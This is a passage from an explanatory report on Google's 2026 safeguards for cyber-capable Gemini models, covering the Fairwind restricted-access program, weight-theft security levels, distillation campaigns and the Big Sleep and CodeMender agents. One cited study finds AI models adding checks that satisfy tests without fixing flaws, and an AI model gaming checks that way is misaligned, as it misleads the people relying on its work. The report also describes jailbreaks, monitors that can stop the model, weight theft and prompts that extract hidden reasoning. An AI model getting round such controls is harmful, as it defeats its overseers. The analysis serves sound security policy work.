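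With a separate endpoint, the developer checks users before their first prompt, so decisions about access don't depend on recognizing dangerous requests. If suppression worked well enough, the public model could also lack the capability altogether, leaving little for a jailbreak to unlock. But anyone who passes the check, honestly or not, can use everything the endpoint offers. The developer also has to run and test two models instead of one.

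Fairwind appears to use the second design. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* promises some partners exclusive access to "Gemini for cyber models", and *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders* (Riley, 2026) reports that members get a version of Argon without the cyber guardrails. Google has not explained how it separates the two versions. They could share the same weights if Google only switched off the filters around the model, but the members' version would need its own weights if Google also undid the refusal training.

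Either way, the separation is weaker than the one in the 2025 paper. The public version of Argon may itself have reached the CCL for cyberattacks. If so, Google is separating a model with safeguards from one without them, and the public gets the capability if the safeguards fail.

### From Flash Cyber to Carbon

Google tried restricted access on a smaller scale before Fairwind. On 21 July 2026 it announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a lightweight model tuned to find, confirm and patch software flaws. Only governments and trusted partners could use it, through Google's code-repair agent, CodeMender. Two of Google's security leaders said the restriction would give defenders a head start while "mitigating against broader misuse" (Quartz, 2026).

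*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced Fairwind on 2 September, with a newer model and more than 650 partners. Since then, Google has used the program for the first stage of its largest releases.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber | Governments and trusted partners |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber | Fairwind members |
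| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind members and Google's own teams |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | The public |
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon | Fairwind members |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | Paying subscribers, developers and businesses |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber | Japanese agencies, financial institutions and infrastructure operators, as an early-access offer |

In a staged release like this, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access later. When Google announced Argon, Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company was withholding it from the public for now. Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* noted that paying developers and subscribers to AI Ultra, Google's top consumer plan, would get access next, but that Google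 had set no date. They waited 13 days.

During those days, defenders could look for flaws in their systems, and Google could keep working on its own safeguards. Riley reports that on 30 September Google was still strengthening its defenses against people who might use Argon for cyberattacks or weapons development. It was also taking part in a voluntary US government process for access to models before release.

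A first stage like this gives Google only limited evidence about the safeguards it will rely on later, because members use a version without the cyber guardrails and few of them are trying to do harm. Google can learn from them how useful the model is against real systems, but it still needs red teams to test whether the public version resists attackers.

Carbon followed the same timetable. In *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it as Google's strongest model, particularly in cybersecurity. A day later, *Google Touts Powerful Cybersecurity Capabilities in Gemini 4 Carbon Model* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that only vetted defenders could use it for now. Google opened it to developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers on 10 November, again after 13 days (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

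The ordinary version of Carbon is therefore no longer reserved for vetted users. Releasebot's *Gemini Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which reprints a Google post first recorded there on 3 December, lists it as available to paying API developers, AI Ultra subscribers and companies that use Gemini for Business. AI Ultra starts at $100 a month in the United States, according to *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026). To use Carbon in Google Search, subscribers must also be adults in a supported country, and they have a daily limit.

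Charging for access does not verify what users intend to do with it. It may deter a curious teenager, but not a group that can register premium accounts automatically.

Google offered Japan a different version, along with CodeMender. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* describes this version, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber, as having enhanced cybersecurity capabilities. This suggests that Google intends to keep a stronger cyber version for approved users even after it sells the ordinary model to everyone else.

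### Who qualifies and on what terms

Google gives priority to governments and national cybersecurity authorities, and to companies that run critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, telephone networks, power supplies and banks. It also prioritizes makers of widely used software, because one repair there can protect millions of people. The program's members include two large security companies, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks.

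An organization applies through its Google Cloud account team. Google then runs a background check to verify the applicant's security history and look for signs of unethical conduct. Google DeepMind lists these conditions for members:

- Only internal teams for cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing (authorized attempts to break into a system) may use the cyber models.
- Each employee has to log in individually, with a second proof of identity that a fake login page can't capture.
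- The organization has to track which employees use the model and how.
- It may not share, pass on or sell its access.
- It may use the model for dual-use work, such as simulating an authorized attack, taking malware apart or working out how a program functions, but only for defense or academic research.

Shah and colleagues describe a review of both the user and the use, and these rules cover both through a background check and a list of permitted tasks. Google can run the background check before it grants access, but it can enforce the task list only if someone checks what members do.

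Google removes Argon's guardrails on cyberattacks for Fairwind members. Nothing in the announcements suggests that members get extra help with biological or chemical weapons, so the safeguards against those weapons presumably stay in place.

What monitoring remains is less clear. Members have to keep track of their own employees. Separate monitors watch Argon's reasoning and actions, and according to Riley they can stop the model if it goes beyond what the user intended. This protects honest users from a model that does too much, but it doesn't stop a dishonest user from requesting an attack, because the model would be doing what that user intended.

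### What Google has not disclosed

TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) noted in July that Google had published no selection criteria for that model. Google now says Fairwind partners must meet "our criteria", but it appears not to have published those either. An organization that Google turns down therefore has little information to guide an appeal or a new application.

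Google also appears not to have published a full list of members or the number of applications it has rejected. It has not explained whether its staff or classifiers check members' conversations for misuse, whether it audits the records members keep, or what happens to a member that breaks the rules.

The missing information about monitoring matters most for safety. Google protects the public version of Argon with refusal training, live screening and account investigations, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Members face fewer of these safeguards on cyberattacks. If Google still screens members' conversations, it might detect a stolen account within minutes. Otherwise, detection depends on how carefully a member, such as a hospital or telephone company, reads its own logs.

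### Whether two weeks is long enough

The main argument for Fairwind is that it gives defenders time to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar tools. Flynn calls the early access a "vital adaptation window." In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including Google, made a similar argument in an open letter. Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, reports that they see a narrow "defenders' window" before AI attacks become more sophisticated. Some of the companies sell AI or security products, so they would benefit if others took the advice.

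An early start helps defenders a lot because they often fix flaws too late. TechRepublic cites a Mandiant estimate that the mean time to exploit a flaw is minus seven days, a negative figure because attackers used some flaws before a patch existed. A defender who finds such a flaw first can fix it before anyone uses it.

Once a flaw is found, someone still has to confirm it, write a fix, test that the fix doesn't break anything and install it on every affected machine. Flynn says that CodeMender can produce a verified patch in minutes instead of weeks. But TechRepublic noted in July that Google had published no figures on how often developers accept CodeMender's patches or how often the patches cause new faults, and no independent tests from real use.

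Suppose a hospital's team spends the first three of its 13 days scanning and confirms 200 flaws. If it can test and install ten fixes a day, it will have fixed 100 by the time the model goes public. A tool that writes each fix in minutes won't raise that number unless the team can also test and install fixes faster.

Many organizations can't move even that fast. A hospital often has to wait for the manufacturer to update a scanner, and a power company can't restart its control equipment whenever it likes. Attackers can also learn from a patch, and Google says they now use AI to work out which flaw it fixes. If a software maker publishes its fix on the twelfth day, most of its customers will still be exposed when the model goes public.

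Two weeks is therefore long enough to find serious flaws, and to fix the worst ones in software that an organization writes and runs itself. It is too short to fix most of the equipment in hospitals and power stations, and much too short for all its users to install the updates.

The lead may be longer than 13 days, though. The version of Argon released to the public on 13 October has guardrails, and as long as these hold, Fairwind members can do things with the model that attackers can't. Some members also had the lighter cyber models weeks or months earlier. The lead ends when someone finds a reliable jailbreak, or when a comparable model without safeguards becomes available elsewhere. Google doesn't control the second and can't predict when either will happen, so defenders can count on only 13 days.

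### Stolen accounts and insiders

Every approved account is a target for thieves. Google hasn't said how many people use the cyber models, but if each of 650 organizations gave access to 20 employees, there would be 13,000 accounts. If each account had a one in 1,000 chance of being stolen in a given year, Google should expect about 13 thefts a year. To keep the yearly chance of any theft below 1 percent, the risk for each account would have to be under about one in 1.3 million.

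The second proof of identity helps a great deal against phishing, a common way to steal accounts. It doesn't help if malware is already running on an employee's computer, because the malware can use the session the employee has logged in to. Security companies and government agencies are also likely targets for foreign intelligence services, which have more patience and money than ordinary criminals.

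An insider at a member organization could misuse the program without stealing access. Google runs background checks on organizations and leaves each member to decide which employees to trust. A penetration tester with permission to attack a client's network could target a different one instead. The model can't easily verify that the second target has agreed, just as Gemini could not distinguish a real hacking contest from a fake one when attackers claimed to be taking part in one.

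This problem is harder with governments, because some both defend networks and break into them. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for example, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Google's terms limit members to defense and research, but Google would struggle to investigate a national security agency and would find it awkward to expel one.

The program is reasonable despite these risks. A thief who takes over a member's account gets a powerful tool, but a few misused accounts are easier to find among 13,000 than among hundreds of millions, if someone monitors them. Members are also identified, bound by contracts, and have reputations to lose. The risk would be much more serious if Google used the same access model for biology, where a single misuse could do irreparable damage.

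### Who is left out

Large organizations are the most likely to qualify, but smaller ones have the weakest defenses. A small town's water company, for example, may have no security team to use the access. Independent researchers, who find many flaws in other people's software, have no employer for Google to check. The rules allow academic research, but Google grants access to organizations rather than individuals.

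Google offers these groups some help, but not early access to its strongest model. Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with publicly available models, and a small company benefits without doing anything when a large software maker repairs a program they both use. According to Flynn, Google's charity, Google.org, has also put $36 million into 35 clinics that give free security help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and local utilities. This support is useful, but it does little for hospitals outside the United States.

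Starting with the largest defenders still makes sense while places are limited, because a flaw in a hospital chain's software affects more patients than one in a single clinic's. The argument gets weaker as the program grows, because 650 organizations is already a lot to supervise and each new member makes it harder to explain why the next applicant has to wait.

### A company that chooses whom to defend

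iMagazine's *Google bawi się w Departament Stanu* (2026), a Polish opinion column whose title compares Google to the US State Department, objects to the program on political grounds. It argues that states are handing technology companies the keys to their infrastructure because they have no alternative.

The complaint has some merit. When Google offers early access to Japanese agencies and banks, its decision resembles foreign policy, and a country without an offer faces the same attackers with less warning. Google also has a commercial interest in the choice, because users apply through its cloud business. A government that comes to depend on these tools would find it hard to refuse Google's terms.

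Members also have to trust Google with some of their code. TechRepublic reports that CodeMender sends selected pieces of code, proposed patches and test results to Google's systems, although the full code stays with the customer. Google says it doesn't train its models on this material, and it keeps session data for up to seven days unless the customer deletes it sooner. During that time, a list of unrepaired flaws in a country's power grid would still be valuable to a spy.

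Anthropic and OpenAI have similar programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives a select group of technology companies, including Google, access to its Claude Mythos model. An organization that one company rejects can try another, which limits the power of each, but in all three programs a private company decides who gets access.

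Publishing the criteria would answer part of the objection with little risk, since an attacker gains almost nothing from knowing that Google prefers hospitals with a clean record. Google could also let an outside body hear appeals, or let governments nominate the organizations in their countries that most need protection, though it would then have to decide which governments to ask.

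## Security Level 2+: protecting model weights from theft

Google can expel a Fairwind member or suspend an attacker's account, but neither measure would stop someone from running a private copy of a model with stolen weights. Since April 2026, the Frontier Safety Framework has recommended a standard called Security Level 2+ for models that reach any of the three misuse CCLs.

### What a thief gets

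Training a frontier model is expensive, but running one is cheap. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 paper from the American research organization RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running a stolen model at less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, so a thief could generate at least 750,000 words for $5. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture (how its parts fit together), but might be able to infer it from the weights.

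If someone stole the weights, most of Google's other safeguards would stop working. The thief could remove the refusals with a little further training and leave out the filters and activation probes, which are separate from the model. Google also couldn't see the thief's conversations with the model. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledges that anyone with the weights can remove "most safeguards". Filtering the training data would still have some effect, though the experiments on small models suggest that a thief with the right text could undo it cheaply.

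The loss is also permanent, because nobody can recall copies that are already on other people's computers. RAND counts at least one leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. It cites leaks from Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024.

### Five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting old software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attackers each one should stop.

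| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Restricted interfaces to the weights, an insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
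| SL4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. Extra protection against one kind of attack doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, because a thief needs only one way in. Even an excellent firewall won't stop a thief who bribes an employee or finds a second copy of the weights on a less secure machine.

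SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

### What Security Level 2+ adds

Google DeepMind created SL2+ partly to fill this gap. It takes SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced outsiders other than states. These may include:

- teams that deal specifically with insider risk
- background checks and identity checks for staff with sensitive access
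- reviews of training data for signs of tampering
- a rule that systems process untrusted inputs only in a sandbox, an environment cut off from everything else
- red teams that imitate well-resourced attackers, including the advanced groups that states often sponsor
- staff who actively search for intruders and can respond at any hour

SL2+ is meant to stop much the same attackers as SL3, but its measures are weaker. The framework recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI research. It describes SL3 as SL2+ with further measures to prevent any one person from accessing the weights alone, harden the infrastructure and keep data from leaving. At SL2+, a team might be watching for an employee who copies the weights, but none of the listed measures requires a second person to approve the access. Google may require this anyway, since it says its security may commonly exceed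 the recommended levels.

Google also follows the goals and principles of RAND's levels rather than the concrete measures, which RAND calls benchmarks. RAND allows for this, describing its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". A company with its own chips and data centers may well have a different way to stop the same attack. But outsiders can check a list of measures much more easily than a goal. They would need Google's penetration test results to know whether its defenses would stop a crime syndicate, and a company has good reason to keep those results private.

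### How the recommendation changed

| Version of the framework | Level for the misuse CCLs |
|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | None assigned yet |
| 2.0, February 2025 | SL2 for CBRN and cyber |
| 3.0, September 2025 | SL2 for CBRN, cyber and manipulation |
| 3.1, April 2026 | SL2+ for all three |

In the first version, Google DeepMind set out five levels of its own, numbered 0 to 4, and planned to match them to CCLs later. At the highest level, people would generally have no access to the weights. Google compared even the first level above ordinary industry practice to level 3 in an interim version of RAND's scale. Google DeepMind (2025) matched levels to CCLs in version 2.0 and chose SL2 for CBRN and cyber. This was lower than the 2024 list might have suggested, though RAND's interim and final scales may not match exactly.

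Google's commitment to stop if security was not ready weakened over time. In version 1.0, Google said it would pause development or take other steps to keep any model from reaching a CCL without appropriate security. In version 2.0, it said a response plan "may involve" a pause. Version 3.1 does not mention a pause, and Google can continue if it judges the existing protection adequate.

### Least privilege and hardened interfaces

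Shah and colleagues begin with the principle of least privilege, under which employees get access to the weights only if, and for as long as, they need it. Employees must prove their identity, for instance with a physical security key, and a dedicated team monitors how they use their access. These measures make theft harder for a dishonest employee and leave an outside hacker with fewer useful accounts to steal.

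Suppose that each person with access has a one in 1,000 chance each year of taking a bribe, giving in to blackmail or losing an account to a hacker. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is about 63 percent a year. With 30 people, it is about 3 percent. If copying the weights also required two people's approval, an attacker would have to compromise two of the 30, and the chance would fall to about 0.04 percent. This assumes the two failures are independent, but an attacker might target two colleagues at once.

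The drawback of limiting access to the weights is that researchers have to wait for permission, and fewer people can fix or improve the model. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about how far to limit access. Some said the weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unrealistic or unjustified.

A hardened interface limits what people with access can take. Programs and employees send requests to the model through a narrow channel that returns answers but never the weights. An engineer can then test the model from a laptop without putting weights there for malware to copy. The developer has to rebuild any tools that read the weights directly, and must also protect the interface well, since attackers will concentrate on it. Researchers who retrain the model or study its internals are harder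 to accommodate, because they need more than its answers.

The size of frontier models helps the defender. RAND says their weights can take up terabytes. A thief copying two terabytes at 100 megabits a second would need about 44 hours. If the hardware limited outgoing data to one megabit a second, the theft would take about six months, giving the defender time to detect it.

However, a limit that low would also restrict customers. At four bytes per token, one megabit a second can serve about 600 people at once, at 50 tokens a second each. This may help explain why the experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal service, but others thought they would do little to stop thieves and would seriously harm legitimate use.

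### Confidential computing

Companies can encrypt weights in storage and when sending them over a network. But to run the model, an ordinary server has to decrypt the weights into memory, where an intruder who controls the server can copy them. Confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted everywhere outside the processor, even while the model is running.

The processor has an area called an enclave, which is isolated from the other software on the machine. The manufacturer builds secret keys into the hardware, and the processor uses them to encrypt everything it sends to memory. Before using the model, a remote user can check that the enclave comes from a legitimate manufacturer and is running the expected code. An intruder who has taken over the rest of the server sees only encrypted data.

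An enclave doesn't protect the weights if the approved code has a flaw that lets them out, or if an attacker can break into the chip itself. It is also harder to train a model in an enclave than to put a finished one there. Shah and colleagues write that training would require larger changes to the infrastructure and make it harder for engineers to find faults. Researchers are working on ways to compute directly on encrypted data without enclaves, but Shah and colleagues consider these methods too inefficient for large language models.

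RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though it was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024. The benchmark for SL4 includes it. Google included AI chips with this feature in the top level of its 2024 framework, but does not list them among its examples for SL2+.

### Why Google does not recommend more

Google DeepMind gives a separate reason for the security level it recommends at each misuse CCL. For CBRN weapons, it says a leak of the model weights could be highly damaging because some of these weapons are difficult to defend against. But the attackers who would gain most from the model have low to medium resources, and Google considers them unlikely to be able to steal the weights.

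This reasoning doesn't account for one person stealing the weights and another using them. An amateur needs no hacking skill to get weights that someone else has made public. A crime syndicate could sell the weights, a disgruntled employee could post them online, or an intelligence agency could steal them and then lose its own copy. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the organizations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy spending on security, and cites a 2017 report that WikiLeaks had obtained a large collection of CIA hacking tools.

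Suppose amateurs have a 0.1 percent chance each year of stealing the weights themselves. Capable thieves have a 5 percent chance, and one in ten of their stolen copies leaks. The amateurs then have a 0.5 percent chance of getting the weights through a leak, five times their chance of stealing them. A company that considered only the amateurs' own abilities would miss most of the risk of amateurs getting the weights.

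SL2+ reduces this problem, because insiders and well-resourced criminals are among the thieves most likely to sell or publish the weights. But Google DeepMind had already used the same point about weak thieves to justify SL2 in version 3.0, and it hardly changed its explanation when it raised the level. The framework doesn't explain why the point now supports a higher level, or why it rules out SL3.

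Google's assumption about weak thieves may also become outdated. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of the RAND report, expects AI models to make attackers with few resources a greater threat to AI companies. Google's September 2026 threat report provides some evidence for this view, describing a criminal who used a group of AI agents to collect login details.

For cyberattacks, Google accepts that well-resourced states might want to steal a capable model. It argues that automated defenses and changes in society's behavior could limit the damage, so higher security is probably not worth the harm to innovation. This argument is more convincing than the one about CBRN weapons, because defenders could use the same model to find and repair flaws, and a software maker can send out a fix far faster than a government can develop and distribute a vaccine.

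But people can adapt to a theft only if they know about it. According to RAND, most intrusions by advanced groups go undiscovered for years, and national security experts say the public never learns of the vast majority of attacks by the best-resourced states. Hospitals and power companies are slow to install fixes even when they know about a flaw. Google's argument is therefore much stronger for a publicized leak than for a theft by a spy agency that uses the weights secretly.

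Google says that harm from manipulation would develop more slowly and that social defenses are viable. That seems reasonable for a risk it still calls exploratory, though a slow campaign may also be harder to notice.

### Copying Gemini through its API

A competitor can acquire some of Gemini's abilities without breaking into Google's systems. It can send Gemini many questions through the API, the interface that customers' programs use, and train its own model on the answers. This is a form of distillation, and Google's terms forbid it without permission.

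In February 2026, Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users usually see only in summary. The prompts covered a wide variety of tasks, which suggested that whoever sent them wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognized the attempt in real time and protected the full reasoning. It found that companies and researchers around the world were behind such attempts. During 2025, it saw no direct attacks on frontier models by the state hacking groups it tracks.

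Later reports describe copying on a much larger scale. In a joint advisory, the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) say that six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, over millions of exchanges. The companies shared premium subscriptions among developers, used proxies to get around geographic restrictions, and switched automatically to another route when a model's developer blocked one.

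Efforts to stop copying at one developer may push it toward another. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three of the six companies. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced the data copiers could collect by around 90 to 99 percent. The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reported that by December, Chinese developers were rushing to distill the latest Gemini models because Anthropic and OpenAI had cracked down.

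The targets include Gemini 4 Carbon, and Google DeepMind is banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), which summarizes that report. Google had already said that it may take legal action and that its real-time defenses can make a model trained on Gemini's answers perform worse. These defenses could also affect honest customers if Google mistakes them for copiers.

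### How copying differs from theft

Someone who steals the weights gets the exact model, including abilities that Google never lets the public use. Training another model to imitate its answers copies only the abilities those answers reveal, and still requires a model to train and enough computing power.

Securing stored weights does little to stop someone from copying a model through its outputs. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who manipulated the model into reproducing its hidden reasoning, without breaking encryption or compromising a database. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks and, at SL3, suggests that developers limit queries from each account. But the campaigns against Claude averaged about 670 exchanges per account, so a limit of 1,000 would not have affected the average account.

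A copy trained on a model's outputs is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, as Anthropic points out. The copy learns to refuse only if its training data contain refusals, and the copier can delete those. But Shah and colleagues suggest that refusals may still limit what can be copied, because if Gemini won't explain how to make a weapon, the copier has no explanation to train on. Lee and colleagues' language experiment supports this, because a new model trained to imitate one whose Korean had been suppressed did not pick up the Korean.

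A copy may therefore lack both Gemini's refusals and the dangerous details that Gemini refused to give. The lack of those details is probably better protection against biological weapons than against cyberattacks, because someone can train the copy in general programming using Gemini's answers to ordinary questions, and that skill is a large part of what a hacker needs.

### How much security is enough

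*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI author, welcomes SL2+ and describes it as especially valuable now that more people see insiders as a serious risk to AI companies. The paper does not argue for a higher level.

The experts RAND consulted largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain, but much less on how to stop states. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by the most capable states. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that achieving it would probably take help from national security agencies. Nevo wants the United States to make a national effort to reach it, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) contains a first set of requirements for AI data centers.

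SL2+ is not meant to stop an intelligence agency, though Google has reason to take the threat from states seriously. RAND notes that Operation Aurora, a cyberattack that began with targeted phishing, compromised trade secrets at leading American companies, including Google.

SL5 would be an extreme requirement for a model that Google sells to the public, but the case for SL3 is fairly strong for models that could help people make CBRN weapons. Google already recommends SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, because their theft could have long-lasting consequences. A leak of a model that helps people make biological weapons would be just as permanent. SL3 would also bar anyone from accessing the weights alone, which would make it harder for one dishonest employee to leak them.

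Stronger protection also takes time to build, and RAND warns that some SL5 measures may take years. Yet Google cleared Gemini 3.1 Pro on CBRN weapons and could not clear Gemini 4 Argon, which came only eight months later.

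## Big Sleep and CodeMender: using AI to strengthen society's defenses

Once someone has stolen a model's weights, Google can no longer control how they use the model, but society can still make harm difficult to cause. Shah and colleagues call this societal readiness. It is the only one of their six safeguards that doesn't depend on controlling access to a dangerous model, so it also works against people who use another company's model or one with published weights. For example, if a power company has repaired the flaws in its software, an attacker with a stolen model has to find another way in.

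Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to strengthen defenses against cyberattacks, biological threats and manipulation. Google has done the most against cyberattacks. It has built two AI agents, Big Sleep to find flaws in software and CodeMender to repair them.

### How Big Sleep finds a flaw

An older automated method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and records which ones make it crash. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) reports that Google's OSS-Fuzz service has found tens of thousands of bugs in open-source software since 2016. But fuzzing can miss a flaw that appears only under an unusual combination of conditions. A language model can search the code for such combinations, such as one function that reserves memory for 100 items while another lets the user enter 101.

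Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, introduced Big Sleep in November 2024. Particle.news' *Google Publishes First 20 Vulnerabilities Found by Big Sleep AI* outlines how it works:

1. The agent searches a program's code for a likely flaw.
2. It tries to reproduce the flaw by triggering it in a running copy of the program.
3. Human experts check the report, because a language model can describe a flaw that doesn't exist.

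The table shows the main results that Google has announced for its AI tools.

| Date | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Big Sleep | A flaw in SQLite that attackers were preparing to use |
| August 2025 | Big Sleep | 20 flaws in open-source programs |
| October 2025 | CodeMender | 72 security fixes in open-source projects over six months |
| November 2025 | Big Sleep | Five flaws in WebKit, the engine of Apple's Safari browser |
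| September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | A critical flaw in software that hospitals use worldwide |

The 20 flaws from August 2025 were in widely used programs such as FFmpeg, which processes video, and ImageMagick, which converts images, according to Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source*. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reports that the flaws' potential impact ranged from low to high. The WebKit flaws could crash the browser or corrupt its memory, according to ThreatCluster's *Google's AI Big Sleep Identifies 5 Vulnerabilities in Safari*.

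Reliable totals for 2026 are harder to find. In *Chrome's 'Big Sleep'*, forum user SysAdmin_Dave (2026) wrote that Google's Chrome team credited AI-assisted fuzzing with helping to find and fix more than 1,072 security bugs in two releases, but an anonymous post is weak evidence for such a large number. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* confirms that both agents have found and fixed flaws in complex systems such as Chrome, but the available excerpts of Google's announcements give no count.

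### How CodeMender repairs it

A report does nothing for users until someone fixes the flaw. Particle.news' *DeepMind Introduces CodeMender, an Autonomous Agent to Fix Software Vulnerabilities* and Briefly's *Google DeepMind Introduces CodeMender, an AI Agent for Automated Code Repair* describe the repair process:

1. CodeMender looks for the cause of the flaw. It examines the code, watches the program run and uses fuzzing.
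2. A Gemini Deep Think model writes possible patches.
3. Automated checks compare the old and new versions to see whether the patch removes the cause without breaking anything else. A second language model criticizes the change.
4. A human researcher reviews any patch that passes, and Google sends it to the project's maintainers.

Since July 2026, Google has also offered CodeMender to customers as a managed service. Poireault (2026), in *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*, reports that CodeMender confirms a flaw is exploitable by building a working attack and running it in a sandbox the customer controls. An agent that can do this could also help an attacker, which is one reason Google reserves its strongest cyber models for vetted users.

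CodeMender can also rewrite code before anyone finds a flaw in it. For example, it changed parts of libwebp, an image library, so that the program checks whether it is staying within its reserved memory. Google DeepMind says these checks would have blocked a 2023 attack on libwebp. Rewriting code this way can protect against a whole class of flaws, including ones no one has found yet.

### Whether the repairs are sound

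Google DeepMind (2025) reported 72 accepted fixes in CodeMender's first six months, in projects of up to 4.5 million lines of code. This shows that the agent can produce patches maintainers want, but not how many they turned down.

*Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two other AI models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on repairing six serious and complex flaws, and both had a low success rate. A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. The models often repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the cause.

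Pogorelec (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* that benchmark scores often don't distinguish stopping a crash from fixing the bug. For example, a program might crash when a file name is longer than 100 characters. A patch that rejects long names in the function that crashed will pass a test with a long name, but an attacker can still get in if a second function reads the same name without checking its length.

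Mierczuk and colleagues did not test CodeMender, whose checks are meant to catch such mistakes, and six difficult flaws are a small sample. Their results are still a good reason to keep the human review, even though it slows the process.

### From discovery to installation

In 2025, Google used intelligence from GTIG and a search by Big Sleep to find a flaw in SQLite, a small database program that developers build into browsers, phones and many apps. Only attackers knew about the flaw, and they were about to use it. SQLite's developers fixed it in version 3.50.2. Google believes this was the first time an AI agent directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in the real world.

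The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use* repeats Google's description of the flaw as critical, but its severity score was 7.2 out of 10, which the standard scale classes as high rather than critical. The case is still impressive because defenders rarely learn of such a flaw before attackers use it.

| Step | What AI can speed up | What still depends on people |
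|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Searching the code and triggering the flaw | Checking that the report is correct |
| Disclosure | Writing a clear report | Maintainers have to read it and decide how urgent it is |
| Repair | Writing and testing a patch | Maintainers have to review and accept it |
| Distribution | Finding products that contain the old version | Each product's maker has to release an update |
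| Installation | Testing the update on copies of a system | Owners have to install it, sometimes after shutting equipment down |

Google normally gives maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw and keeps the technical details private while they work. Many maintainers are volunteers, and Kilian and Ingram acknowledge that finding more flaws adds to their work. CodeMender produced 72 fixes in six months, or 12 a month. OSS-Fuzz has found "tens of thousands" of bugs in ten years, and even a low estimate of 20,000 would be about 170 a month. Not all of these are security flaws, but the gap helps explain why Google began adding automated patches to OSS-Fuzz in July 2026. Google is also helping to fund open-source maintainers so they can handle the large number of AI-generated reports.

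Google can avoid most of these delays on its own servers. AI agents scan every code change before Google deploys it there, according to *Using AI agents to secure Google infrastructure* (Lagar-Cavilla and Ranganathan, 2026). A flaw the agents catch at this stage never reaches a user, so nobody has to install a patch.

Kovacs reports that Google said Gemini 4 Argon found a critical flaw in software used by hospitals worldwide. The discovery protects a hospital only after the software's maker releases a fix and the hospital installs it.

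### What attackers learn from a patch

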